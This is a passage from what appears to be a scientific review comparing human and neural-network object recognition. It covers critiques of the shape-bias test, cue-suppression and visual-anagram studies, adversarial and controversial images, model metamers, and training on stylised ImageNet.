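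Despite their high shape bias, the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 stay far below the human ceiling in κ. Their accuracy also dropped by 50 percent when the images were rotated by 90 degrees, even though rotation leaves an object's shape intact.

Conversely, CLIP came close to the human ceiling on Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes, although a large version of CLIP has a shape bias of only about 60 percent. A model that follows texture when it conflicts with shape can still do well on silhouettes, because they have no surface texture.

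## What the shape-bias score does and does not measure

Since 2022, several groups have questioned whether the shape-bias score is a sound measure of preference. They object to the formula, the images and how people gave their answers. The original study found a shape bias of 96 percent for people and 22 percent for ResNet-50, and some of the objections do not narrow that gap.

### The ratio leaves out how much a network recognises

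Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that names the shape on 8 percent of images and the texture on 2 percent has the same shape bias, 80 percent, as one that names them on 80 and 20 percent, even though the first network recognises very little. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures without getting better at recognising shapes.

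Kim and colleagues stored ResNets at decreasing numerical precision, from 32 bits down to 2. ImageNet accuracy fell, but shape bias rose. Anyone who looked only at shape bias would have thought the damaged networks were becoming more human-like.

The objection matters little for comparing people with ResNet-50, because people also named the shape on far more of the images. The ratio is riskier for ranking networks, but reporting the shares of images classified by shape and by texture beside it would remove most of the problem.

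Kim and colleagues also object to the restriction to sixteen categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test records "cat" because rabbits are not among the sixteen. Under this restriction, the CNNs in their study named the shape on 20 percent of the images and the texture on 30 percent. With all 1,000 labels available, the figures were 4 and 21 percent. However, people had to choose from the same sixteen categories, so the restriction makes the task more similar for people and networks. Removing it also doesn't make ResNet-50 look more human, since its shape bias falls from 22 percent to 18 or 19.

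### The cues are unequal and leak into each other

A fair test of preference between shape and texture needs the two cues to be about equally easy to recognise, and style transfer does not guarantee this. In one cue-conflict image, elephant skin almost completely hides the shape of a keyboard, and in another, a texture of clocks hides the shape of a bear to the same degree.

Kim and colleagues had 22 people name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants were right about the shape 78 percent of the time and the texture only 42 percent. Agreement among them, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

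People's shape bias may therefore have been as high as 96 percent partly because they could not identify some of the textures. The same problem affects the control experiment in which people tried to go by texture but still favoured shape. They may have found shape hard to ignore, as Geirhos and colleagues concluded, or they may have relied on it when they did not recognise the texture. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

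Unlike people, CNNs recognise the texture in these images far more often than the shape. People and networks saw the same images, so a weak texture cue cannot by itself explain why they differ. But a weak texture cue does make it harder to separate which cue an observer prefers from which cues it can recognise.

The shape and texture cues also overlap. The "bottle" textures, for example, contain small bottle shapes. To test for overlap more generally, Kim and colleagues checked whether networks recognised the same categories well in the stylised images as in silhouettes and edge drawings, which show only shape. If the cues were separate, accuracy on the shape cue should correlate with accuracy on both silhouettes and edge drawings, and accuracy on the texture cue with neither. Instead, shape-cue accuracy correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings, and texture-cue accuracy also correlated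 somewhat with accuracy on the shape-only pictures.

REFINED-BIAS, the proposed replacement, puts shape and texture cues in separate pictures. It uses ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and brain coral. For the shape pictures, software isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture pictures, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. People recognised 99 percent of the shapes and 87 percent of the textures. CNNs, choosing from all 1,000 labels, recognised 46 percent of the shapes and 63 percent of the textures.

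The test scores shape and texture separately, by how high the correct label ranks among all of a network's labels:

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1 / rank of the correct label

Here N is the number of pictures. A correct label in first place counts as 1, in second place as 0.5 and in hundredth place as 0.01. The separate scores reveal differences that the original ratio misses:

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on the original images |
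|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 (sees patches of 9 by 9 pixels) | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |
| CMT-B (combines convolutions with a transformer) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 30% |

Adversarial training more than tripled ResNet-50's shape bias, but the network became worse at recognising both shape and texture. CMT-B has a low shape bias but the highest shape sensitivity in the table.

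ResNet-50's sensitivities to shape and texture are almost equal. This means only that the network recognises the contours of things like hourglasses about as well as the surfaces of things like strawberries. It doesn't show that the network is neutral between shape and texture, because the test contains no conflict between the two, and the shapes and textures come from different categories. Another choice of categories could give a different balance.

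### Texture fills the background

Style transfer also fills the background with texture, whereas in the experiments with children the texture belonged to the object. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested how much the background texture matters by fading the background of the cue-conflict images to white in six steps.

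In another version of the test, each trial used three pictures: a reference, a shape match with a different texture, and a texture match with a different shape. The researchers fed each picture to a network and recorded the activity of its second-to-last layer as a list of numbers. If the reference's list was closer to the shape match's list than to the texture match's, the trial counted as a shape choice. Otherwise it counted as a texture choice, so chance was 50 percent. The method also worked for untrained networks.

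With the full background, ResNet-50 chose the shape in 2 percent of trials. Every network chose the shape more often as the background faded. Against a plain white background, vision transformers, including CLIP, reached 70 to 80 percent, while the standard ResNet-50 was only slightly above chance. A ResNet-50 trained without labels reached nearly 100 percent.

Shape choices need cautious interpretation because an untrained ResNet-50 also made them fairly often. The reference and the shape match had the same outline in the same position, so a network could choose the match by comparing which pixels were white. When the objects were moved and resized to control for this, the networks still chose shape more often than texture. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, which are closest to the children's task, shape choices were less common, and some networks preferred texture when the objects were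 large.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) repeated the background test on 86 networks, using a shape-bias score that corrects for how well each network recognises shapes. Removing the background raised scores substantially across the set. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the one that training on stylised images produced on the original test. Masking the background adds no shape information to the picture and doesn't change the network, so a higher score need not mean better perception of shape.

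The background explains part of the networks' texture preference but not why people differ from them, because people saw the same backgrounds and still went by shape. The 32 people whom Geirhos and colleagues had tested on silhouettes cut out of textures and placed on white also favoured shape. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its surroundings, which would also be a difference from human vision, though not a preference for texture.

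The networks still leaned towards texture in that experiment. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute this to how the pictures were made. Filling a cat's silhouette with a piece of another photograph erases the cat's eyes and legs and can bring in recognisable parts of the other object, whereas fading the background of a stylised picture keeps the contours inside the cat.

### People answered by clicking on icons

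In the original experiment, people chose from sixteen icons showing object outlines. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that someone who noticed both a cat's shape and an elephant's skin might have clicked on the cat because the icons made the task seem to be about shape. Burgert and colleagues raise the same objection.

The concern about the icons is reasonable, and the control experiments do not settle it because they used the same icons. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names in alphabetical order, but they used no cue-conflict images, so their results cannot establish how much the icons mattered. Showing people the original images with written labels would test this directly. Even if the icons had a sizeable effect, they probably would not account for most of the difference between 22 and 96 percent, so a gap would remain.

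### Removing cues instead of setting them in conflict

Burgert and colleagues abandoned conflict altogether. They removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of the usual sixteen categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty people saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds in one of five versions:

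- unaltered
- cut into a 3 by 3 grid of pieces and shuffled, to disrupt global shape (the overall arrangement of the object)
- cut into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled, to disrupt local shape (the contours of its parts) as well
- smoothed with a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels of similar colour and so removes surface detail but keeps most strong edges
- converted to greyscale

The results are the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept:

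| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

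ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy on images without texture and almost three quarters on images without local shape. The researchers conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. Modern training reduced that dependence in ResNet-50, but EfficientNet, also trained with an advanced recipe, lost even more accuracy than the basic ResNet-50 without local shape. CLIP's results were the closest to those of people.

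The scoring was stricter for networks than for people, because a network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50 percent. When the researchers instead treated the most probable category as the network's answer, the accuracy that remained without local shape rose from 28 to 36 percent for the basic ResNet-50 and from 65 to 75 percent for ConvNeXtV2. The order of the effects stayed the same, but ConvNeXtV2 was now about level with people.

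Comparisons between the columns are less reliable because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 15 to 20 percent of the edge structure. A stronger filter would presumably have reduced the networks' accuracy more. The results also depend on the task. When a ResNet-50 had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, it kept on average 62 percent of its accuracy without texture and 24 percent without local shape. Losing texture was no longer a minor handicap, although the network still depended more on local shape in 88 percent of the categories.

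The same architecture also relied on different features when trained on different kinds of images. ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images lost more performance without texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and most of those trained on medical images lost more without colour. The features a model relies on therefore depend on what is useful in its training data, not only on its architecture.

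### Preference and reliance are different quantities

A network might be able to recognise a cat from its outline alone or from its fur alone. It would still answer "cat" if either cue were removed, so its reliance on each, measured this way, would be zero. But in an image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the two cues indicate different animals. If the network chose the elephant in every such conflict, its shape bias would be 0 percent.

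Preference concerns which cue wins when two cues disagree, and reliance concerns how much accuracy disappears with a cue:

reliance = 1 − (accuracy without the cue / original accuracy)

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) draws the same distinction and adds that a network may encode shape internally even when texture determines its answer. ResNet-50 can therefore classify by texture in 78 percent of conflicts and still lose only 20 percent of its accuracy when the texture is smoothed away.

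Low reliance on a cue may mean that a system ignores the cue, or that it uses the cue but has good alternatives. When images were cut into a 3 by 3 grid and the pieces were shuffled, people lost 3 percent of their accuracy and ResNet-50 lost 17 percent. People's smaller loss is more likely due to their ability to recognise a cat from whatever remains, such as a face that fits inside one piece, than to a weaker dependence on global shape.

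### Is "local shape" another name for texture?

The titles of the two papers contradict each other, but the two groups also distinguish texture from shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which can include small shapes, such as the bottles in a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and they count the contours of parts as shape. A row of claws could therefore count as texture under the first definition and as local shape under the second. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the networks' answers in the cue-conflict test may have reflected local shape.

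*Position*, an ICML 2026 paper on texture bias, attributes much of the disagreement to flawed methods and to mistaking sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. It compares conflict and suppression using simple, tightly controlled images, and finds that standard CNNs consistently favour texture over global shape when the two conflict.

So part of the dispute is about terminology. Both sides have evidence that standard CNNs depend heavily on small regions of an image, as Baker and colleagues argued in 2018. In the suppression results, though, ResNet-50 lost 72 percent of its accuracy when images were cut into a 6 by 6 grid and the pieces, each about 37 pixels wide, were shuffled. A network that only tallied much smaller patches would lose little, because most of those patches would survive intact. Either ResNet-50 uses contours that run across several pieces, or something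 about the shuffled images misleads it.

Shuffling does add something misleading, since every seam between two pieces creates a false edge. To measure the effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled picture and laid them over the original, leaving the pieces in their proper places:

| Network | Number of pieces | Accuracy kept with seams only | Accuracy kept when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
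| ResNet-50, basic training | 16 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 64 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 16 | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 64 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 16 | 96% | 86% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 64 | 91% | 35% |

The researchers correctly conclude that false edges alone do not explain the losses. But the seams alone produced about half of the basic ResNet-50's loss with 64 pieces, and most of the modern-trained version's loss with 16. The seams also slightly interrupt real contours, so false edges do not account for all of this effect. The control did not include the 36-piece grid from the main experiment or any human participants. The 28 percent figure therefore reflects both reliance on local shape and sensitivity to seams, in unknown proportions.

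### Testing the shape of the whole object

A clean test of global shape would keep every local detail and change only the arrangement. Doshi and colleagues built one from visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same sixteen square pieces. For instance, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

The pairs come from a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the model estimates how to make the picture look more like a wolf. A program then rearranges the picture's pieces, and the model estimates how to make the new arrangement look more like an elephant. The program moves the second estimate back into the first arrangement and combines the two estimates. The finished pieces look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

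The test has 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which an observer recognises both pictures. Random guessing would get 1 pair in 81 right, or about 1.2 percent. A network that relied only on what the pieces contain would give the same answer to both pictures, so it would score zero.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|
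| BagNet-33 (sees patches of 33 by 33 pixels) | 61% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 76% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with text | 75% | 77.8% |

The last network and the ViT trained with labels have similar architectures and score nearly the same on ImageNet, yet one solves more than three times as many anagrams as the other. The best networks came close to the human score. People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds and answered by clicking on icons, but in this test the icons could not bias them towards shape over texture, because the texture did not suggest a competing answer.

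The low scores of the BagNets, which process small patches across the seams but nothing larger, suggest that a network can't solve the anagrams using only the seams, where different pieces meet in the two pictures. DINOv2's score collapsed when Doshi and colleagues let patches in its middle layers exchange information only with patches at most one or two steps away, but it hardly changed when they allowed only exchanges over longer distances. The ViT trained with labels depended less on distant patches.

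Another analysis compared how similarly a network represents different pairs of pictures. The final layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained with text, represented two wolves made of different pieces more similarly than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. In ResNet-50, the shared pieces mattered more all the way to the last layer.

With only 72 pairs, ResNet-50's score is uncertain by about 9 percentage points in either direction. Requiring two correct answers per pair also means that ordinary errors lower the score sharply. A network that recognised each picture 41 percent of the time, independently, would get only 17 percent of the pairs right. The pictures also imitate paintings, which are probably far more common in web training data than in ImageNet. Some of SigLIP's lead may come from training on such pictures, though this would not explain why DINOv2 needs long-range exchanges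 to solve them.

Shape bias correlates only moderately with the anagram score (0.64 across the 86 networks). Three kinds of training that raise shape bias, including training on stylised images, had little or no effect on the anagram score. This weakens one of the arguments for REFINED-BIAS. Kim and colleagues judged shape tests partly by whether networks trained to favour shape scored higher. These networks did on REFINED-BIAS, but not on the tests of Tartaglini and Burgert. If such training does little for the perception of whole objects, a test that shows no improvement may be the more accurate one.

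### Differences that appear under every method

People and standard CNNs trained on ImageNet differ in all of these tests. ResNet-50 favours texture when shape and texture conflict, and favours shape only slightly when the background is white. CNNs recognise isolated textures better than isolated shapes, whereas people do the reverse. Smoothing away surface detail reduces ResNet-50's accuracy about ten times as much as it reduces people's, even in the study that rejects a texture bias. ResNet-50 also fails most of the anagrams. These networks use an object's overall shape much less than people do and depend more on local detail, though "texture bias" may be the wrong name for this.

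This does not hold for networks in general. CLIP scores within about three percentage points of people whichever cue is removed, and other models trained with text approach the human score on the anagrams. The clearest remaining difference is that a large CLIP model favours shape much less strongly than people do when shape and texture conflict. Such models seem able to use the shape of a whole object but give it less weight than people do when texture indicates a different object. The size of this difference is uncertain because none of these studies tested people with both written labels to choose from and conflicting cues that were equally easy to recognise.

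## Images optimised to expose differences

Cue-conflict and suppression tests can only detect differences that a researcher thought to look for, such as a preference for texture. A computer can also search for images to which a network responds differently from people, or from another network, without anyone choosing a cue beforehand.

Ordinary test images are poor at exposing differences between models because different strategies can give the same answers on them. The more accurate of two networks may even be the less human-like. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners tend to photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. It might score higher than a network that relies on the animals themselves.

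Collecting more human answers about ordinary images may not help distinguish between models. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that functionally different networks predicted people's odd-one-out choices equally well after each network's output was fitted to a very large set of such choices.

Most searches for these images keep the network's weights fixed, unlike training, and adjust an image's pixels in many small steps until the network responds in a chosen way.

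### Features that people do not see

An adversarial image is designed to make a network fail. In the best-known kind, each pixel changes by at most a small amount, so a person still sees a bear while the network classifies it as a truck. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network is responding to real information rather than malfunctioning.

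They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero. With two possible labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y × f(x) > 0

The feature is robust if the average of y × f(x) stays above zero even when an adversary alters every image, within the allowed limit, to make that product as low as possible. Furriness might be robust, because tiny changes to pixels don't make a cat look hairless. A faint pattern that is slightly more common in pictures of cats could be useful but not robust.

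To find out whether networks can learn from such patterns, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network classified it as a chosen wrong category, then labelled the picture with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

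When the wrong labels were random, the new network was right 63.3 percent of the time. In another version, the wrong label depended on the true one, so that every dog, for instance, was labelled a cat. A network that learned the visible features from these labels would call ordinary dogs cats. The new network still got 43.7 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A network trained on the original pictures and labels got 95.3 percent right.

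The 43.7 percent result is the stronger evidence. With random labels, the alterations could have added weak traces of robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that a network can get a little accuracy from these. In the version that gave 43.7 percent, the robust features pointed to the wrong answer, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the category of ordinary pictures.

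So a network can classify ordinary pictures fairly well using information that people don't notice. The experiment does not show how much a normally trained network depends on that information. Not all adversarial images work this way, either. Preetum Nakkiran has constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some non-robust features are small patterns entangled with robust ones, which would make them less alien than the alterations suggest.

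It is unclear why people don't use these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) mentions limited visual acuity and an inability to take in fine patterns spread across a whole image as possible reasons. If acuity is the reason, part of the difference between people and models comes from the eye rather than from what people have learned about cats and dogs.

### Whether people can guess the network's label

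In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) asked whether people find networks' mistakes as baffling as researchers had assumed. Most of their experiments used "fooling images", patterns that look like nothing in particular but that a network confidently labels as an object. AlexNet, for example, labelled a round golden blob "bagel". Two hundred people saw 48 such images, each with AlexNet's label and a random label from the set, and guessed which was AlexNet's. They were right 74 percent of the time.

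In a harder version, people chose among all 48 labels, and 88 percent of them agreed with AlexNet more often than chance. The figure was 90 percent when people were simply asked "What is this?"

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to counting people in this way. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice, plus half of those who matched it once. By that rule, 45 percent of blindfolded people would agree with the network. Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to calculate average agreement instead:

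| Images | Choice | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight images for each label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | Two labels | 73% | 50% |
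| Altered 3D objects | Two labels | 60% | 50% |

Every figure is above chance, but each of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on fewer than half of the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement. For example, the image that AlexNet labelled "chain-link fence" looks like a chain-link fence. Agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance.

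Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or rough shape. They tested this on ten of the images, using new sets of four labels for objects that shared a visible feature. For an orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, people could choose "volcano", "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp". People chose the network's label 28.5 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected by chance, compared with 49.8 percent when the other labels were random.

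Some drop was inevitable because the researchers picked competing labels that resembled the image. The network, however, chose from all of ImageNet's labels and still gave its answer more than 99 percent confidence, though this is less impressive because the search had optimised the images to produce high confidence.

The choice of image mattered just as much. For the same ten categories, agreement was well above chance with the most recognisable fooling image of each and below chance with the least recognisable. On new static-like images generated for AlexNet and ResNet-18, people matched the networks no better than chance overall, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image. People did no better on images that fooled at least nine of ten networks.

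The published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* concludes that people and machines prioritise, "or can prioritize", some of the same features. The data support only the weaker claim, that they can. A person who rejects "pinwheel" because the blob is round and golden may be using a feature that AlexNet also uses, but this doesn't mean the person sees a bagel.

Zhou and Firestone attribute people's failures on other images to the limits of human acuity. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produced both the images people could match and those they could not. Networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, and these are changes that people can easily see.

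### Small changes that shift human choices

Alterations that look like faint noise are a stricter test of whether people share the networks' sensitivities than fooling images, which have visible structure that people can reason about. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that alterations which fooled many networks also influenced people who saw the pictures briefly. According to Dujmović and colleagues, the pictures were shown for around 70 milliseconds and human accuracy dropped by less than 10 percent.

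In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. The researchers had altered one to make networks more likely to answer "cat" and the other "truck". In some blocks of trials, people chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Both versions were plainly omelettes, so people could not choose based on the main content of the picture. Nor could they do well by always choosing the sharper or cleaner version, because the right answer depended on the question.

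When pixels changed by at most 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the version the alteration favoured 52 percent of the time. A network not used to make the alterations chose it 85.3 percent of the time. With changes of up to 16 levels, the effect on people grew but remained small.

People therefore pick up some of the information in these alterations, but it rarely decides what they see. The alterations also came from a group of networks, which probably favours patterns that many systems respond to. Human choices on individual images correlated only weakly with those of a separate network (0.13 to 0.29 in the three main experiments).

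How an altered image looks to people also depends on the network used to make it. When people compared alterations made with a transformer and with a CNN, they more often chose the transformer's as closer to the target category. The transformer's alterations also followed the edges in the picture more closely. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) cites a finding by Guy Gaziv and colleagues that networks with adversarial training can produce small alterations that substantially change human perception, whereas standard networks can't.

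### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Adversarial alterations affect a network but hardly affect people. A network can also be unaffected by changes that make an object unrecognisable to people. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same because they produce the same response in the eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) constructed the equivalent for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

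Researchers start with a photograph and record the network's activity at one stage of processing. A computer then adjusts the pixels of a random-noise image until it produces nearly the same activity at that stage. Because signals in these networks run one way, the two images also match at every later stage, and the network gives them the same label. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they would put the new image in the same category as the photograph, even if they could see that the two images differed.

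About twenty people per experiment classified the images in the sixteen-category task. They recognised metamers from early stages, which look much like the original photographs. Recognition fell for metamers from later stages and was close to chance for those from the last stages, many of which look like noise. This happened with all ten standard networks in the main experiments, five of which were trained on larger datasets than ImageNet's usual training set.

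Neither training without labels nor training on stylised images, which makes networks rely more on shape, solved the problem. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, but those from late network stages were still less recognisable than photographs. The networks that were most accurate on the 2021 benchmark's unusual images did not have more recognisable metamers. A network can therefore classify silhouettes and noisy images well, or rely more on shape than texture, and still be insensitive to differences that matter to people.

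Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers. Across models and stages, the metamers that other networks recognised well were also the ones that people recognised well. Much of a network's invariance is therefore specific to that network rather than a general difference between people and machines. This limits what one can infer from the high error consistency between CNNs, because they may misclassify the same silhouettes and still give unrelated answers to an image optimised for one of them.

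Each person might likewise have private metamers that nobody else would recognise. Researchers can't construct them because the search needs detailed access to the responses inside a brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that private metamers are unavoidable, since changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks. Those results show that a recognition system can have fewer of them, but don't show how many each person has.

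The search for metamers also finds only some of the images that a network treats as equivalent. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different method and found images further from the original photograph. When these images were generated from the late stages of standard networks, other networks recognised them far better than they recognised metamers. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers optimised for several CNNs at once can look natural and recognisable even at late stages. Unrecognisable metamers prove that a network ignores some differences that matter to people, but they may not be typical of everything it ignores.

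### Images on which two networks disagree

Making an adversarial image requires some assumption about the right answer, usually that a tiny change leaves it the same. Golan and colleagues avoid this by searching for controversial stimuli, images to which two networks give different labels. If network A sees a 7 and network B sees a 3, a person's answer cannot agree with both. The computer tries to maximise this score:

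score = min[A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7)]

Here A(7) is the probability network A gives to a 7 being present, and so on. Suppose A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 7. The four terms are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the score is 0.7, just below the researchers' threshold of 0.75 for a controversial image.

One study compared nine models of handwritten digit recognition, a task that very different models perform almost perfectly. Thirty people rated how likely it was that each digit was present in 100 ordinary images and 720 controversial ones, which were optimised so that two models would classify them as different digits. People could give every digit a probability of zero. Pairs of standard classifiers mostly produced images in which people saw no digit, which counted against both networks.

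A generative model best predicted people's ratings. It learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for a given image. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10 categories and 60 people, the best model had learned both to classify images and to model their distribution.

These results hint that people do something similar, but the evidence is mixed. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the combined model did not predict people's judgements significantly better than two adversarially trained networks did. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the best predictor was a standard classifier pretrained on ImageNet. No model in either experiment reached the human ceiling.

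Recent studies have extended the method to other images and larger networks. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), the early layers of different networks made similar predictions about randomly chosen pairs of faces, but their predictions clearly differed for optimised pairs.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four large, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two CNNs and two transformers. For each pair of networks, they searched for images that the two confidently classified differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". They adjusted the 130 numbers that controlled an image generator instead of adjusting pixels directly, which kept the images object-like. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels for the resulting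 1,008 images, with no time limit.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks with people, on images made to split it from another network | 48.6–51.3% |
| The majority of other people with each person, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| 17 other robust networks with people, on all images (average) | 67.3% |
| Two people, on all images (average) | 81.3% |

The average in the first row had to be 50 percent, however well the networks predict people's choices. Each image was made so that two networks would disagree, and each human answer matches exactly one of them, so one network can score higher only if another scores lower. The informative result is that none of the four networks stood out. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, apart from normal human variability, that network scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent.

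The 17 other networks better indicate the general gap, because the search did not target them. They still agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. This comparison is still somewhat biased against the networks, since the search looked for images on which similar networks disagree. The 17 agreed with each other only 67.2 percent of the time. All the models were ImageNet classifiers, so the result may not hold for vision-language models.

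### Whether unnatural images matter

People never see most of these images in daily life, so the images may reveal little about everyday recognition. A standard classifier must also give some label to a patch of noise, although it learned only to tell objects apart, so its answer is arguably not much of a mistake.

Golan and colleagues partly met this objection by letting both people and networks answer that no digit was present. They also trained one network on pictures without digits, and it still found digits in images that meant nothing to people. Reznik and colleagues meet the objection better. Their images don't always look natural, but people largely agreed on how to classify them, and the networks still gave different answers.

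The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is the best evidence of a link between adversarial alterations and everyday images. The new network was trained on artificial pictures, but what it learned worked on ordinary ones. At least some of the information that these alterations exploit is therefore present in the pictures on which people and networks usually agree.

These methods deliberately search for extreme cases, so they can't show how often a person and a network would disagree in ordinary use. Comparing errors on a representative set of photographs is a better way to measure that. Optimised images are more useful for testing whether two systems follow the same decision rule, since one reliable disagreement shows that they don't. But two people don't follow exactly the same rule either, so to show that networks differ from people in general, the gap between people and networks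 has to be larger than the gap between people. The study by Reznik and colleagues did find a larger gap, although nobody has been able to optimise images against an individual person in the same way.

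## Changing the training to see what moves

Finished models usually differ in architecture, training images and training objective, so comparing them rarely shows which difference matters. In a training experiment, researchers change one part of the training, keep the rest the same and test the resulting network. Most of these experiments have tried to change which cues a network uses, how well it handles distorted images, or how closely its errors match people's. If a single human-like way of seeing lay behind all three, a change that improved one should improve the others, but in several experiments it did not.

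### Photographs repainted in other styles

To weaken ResNet-50's preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues trained it on Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph is redone in the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline, but brushstrokes replace its fur, so texture no longer indicates the label. The team used a faster style-transfer method than the one behind the cue-conflict images. If they had used the same method for both, a network might have done well on the cue-conflict test just by learning that method's quirks.

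They checked that texture had lost its value by training BagNets, the networks limited to small patches (here 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide). The table shows how often the right label was among a network's top five answers:

| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained and tested on stylised images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
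| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches go a long way with photographs, but a network needs larger structures to recognise the stylised images.

Training on these images gave ResNet-50 a strong shape bias and made it more accurate under almost every distortion the researchers tested, including noise and low contrast, although it had not trained on any of them. Blur was the exception, perhaps because paintings contain much fine detail and the network had learned to rely on sharp edges. The researchers' explanation for the improvement is that noise, rain and snow easily disturb texture but leave an object's shape mostly intact.

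However, the stylised images also vary much more than photographs do, and practice with variety could make a network more tolerant whether or not it uses shape. Two more networks help to separate these explanations. One trained on photographs and stylised images together, and the other did the same and then trained further on photographs alone. The last column below is a score out of 100 for locating objects in a different collection of photographs.

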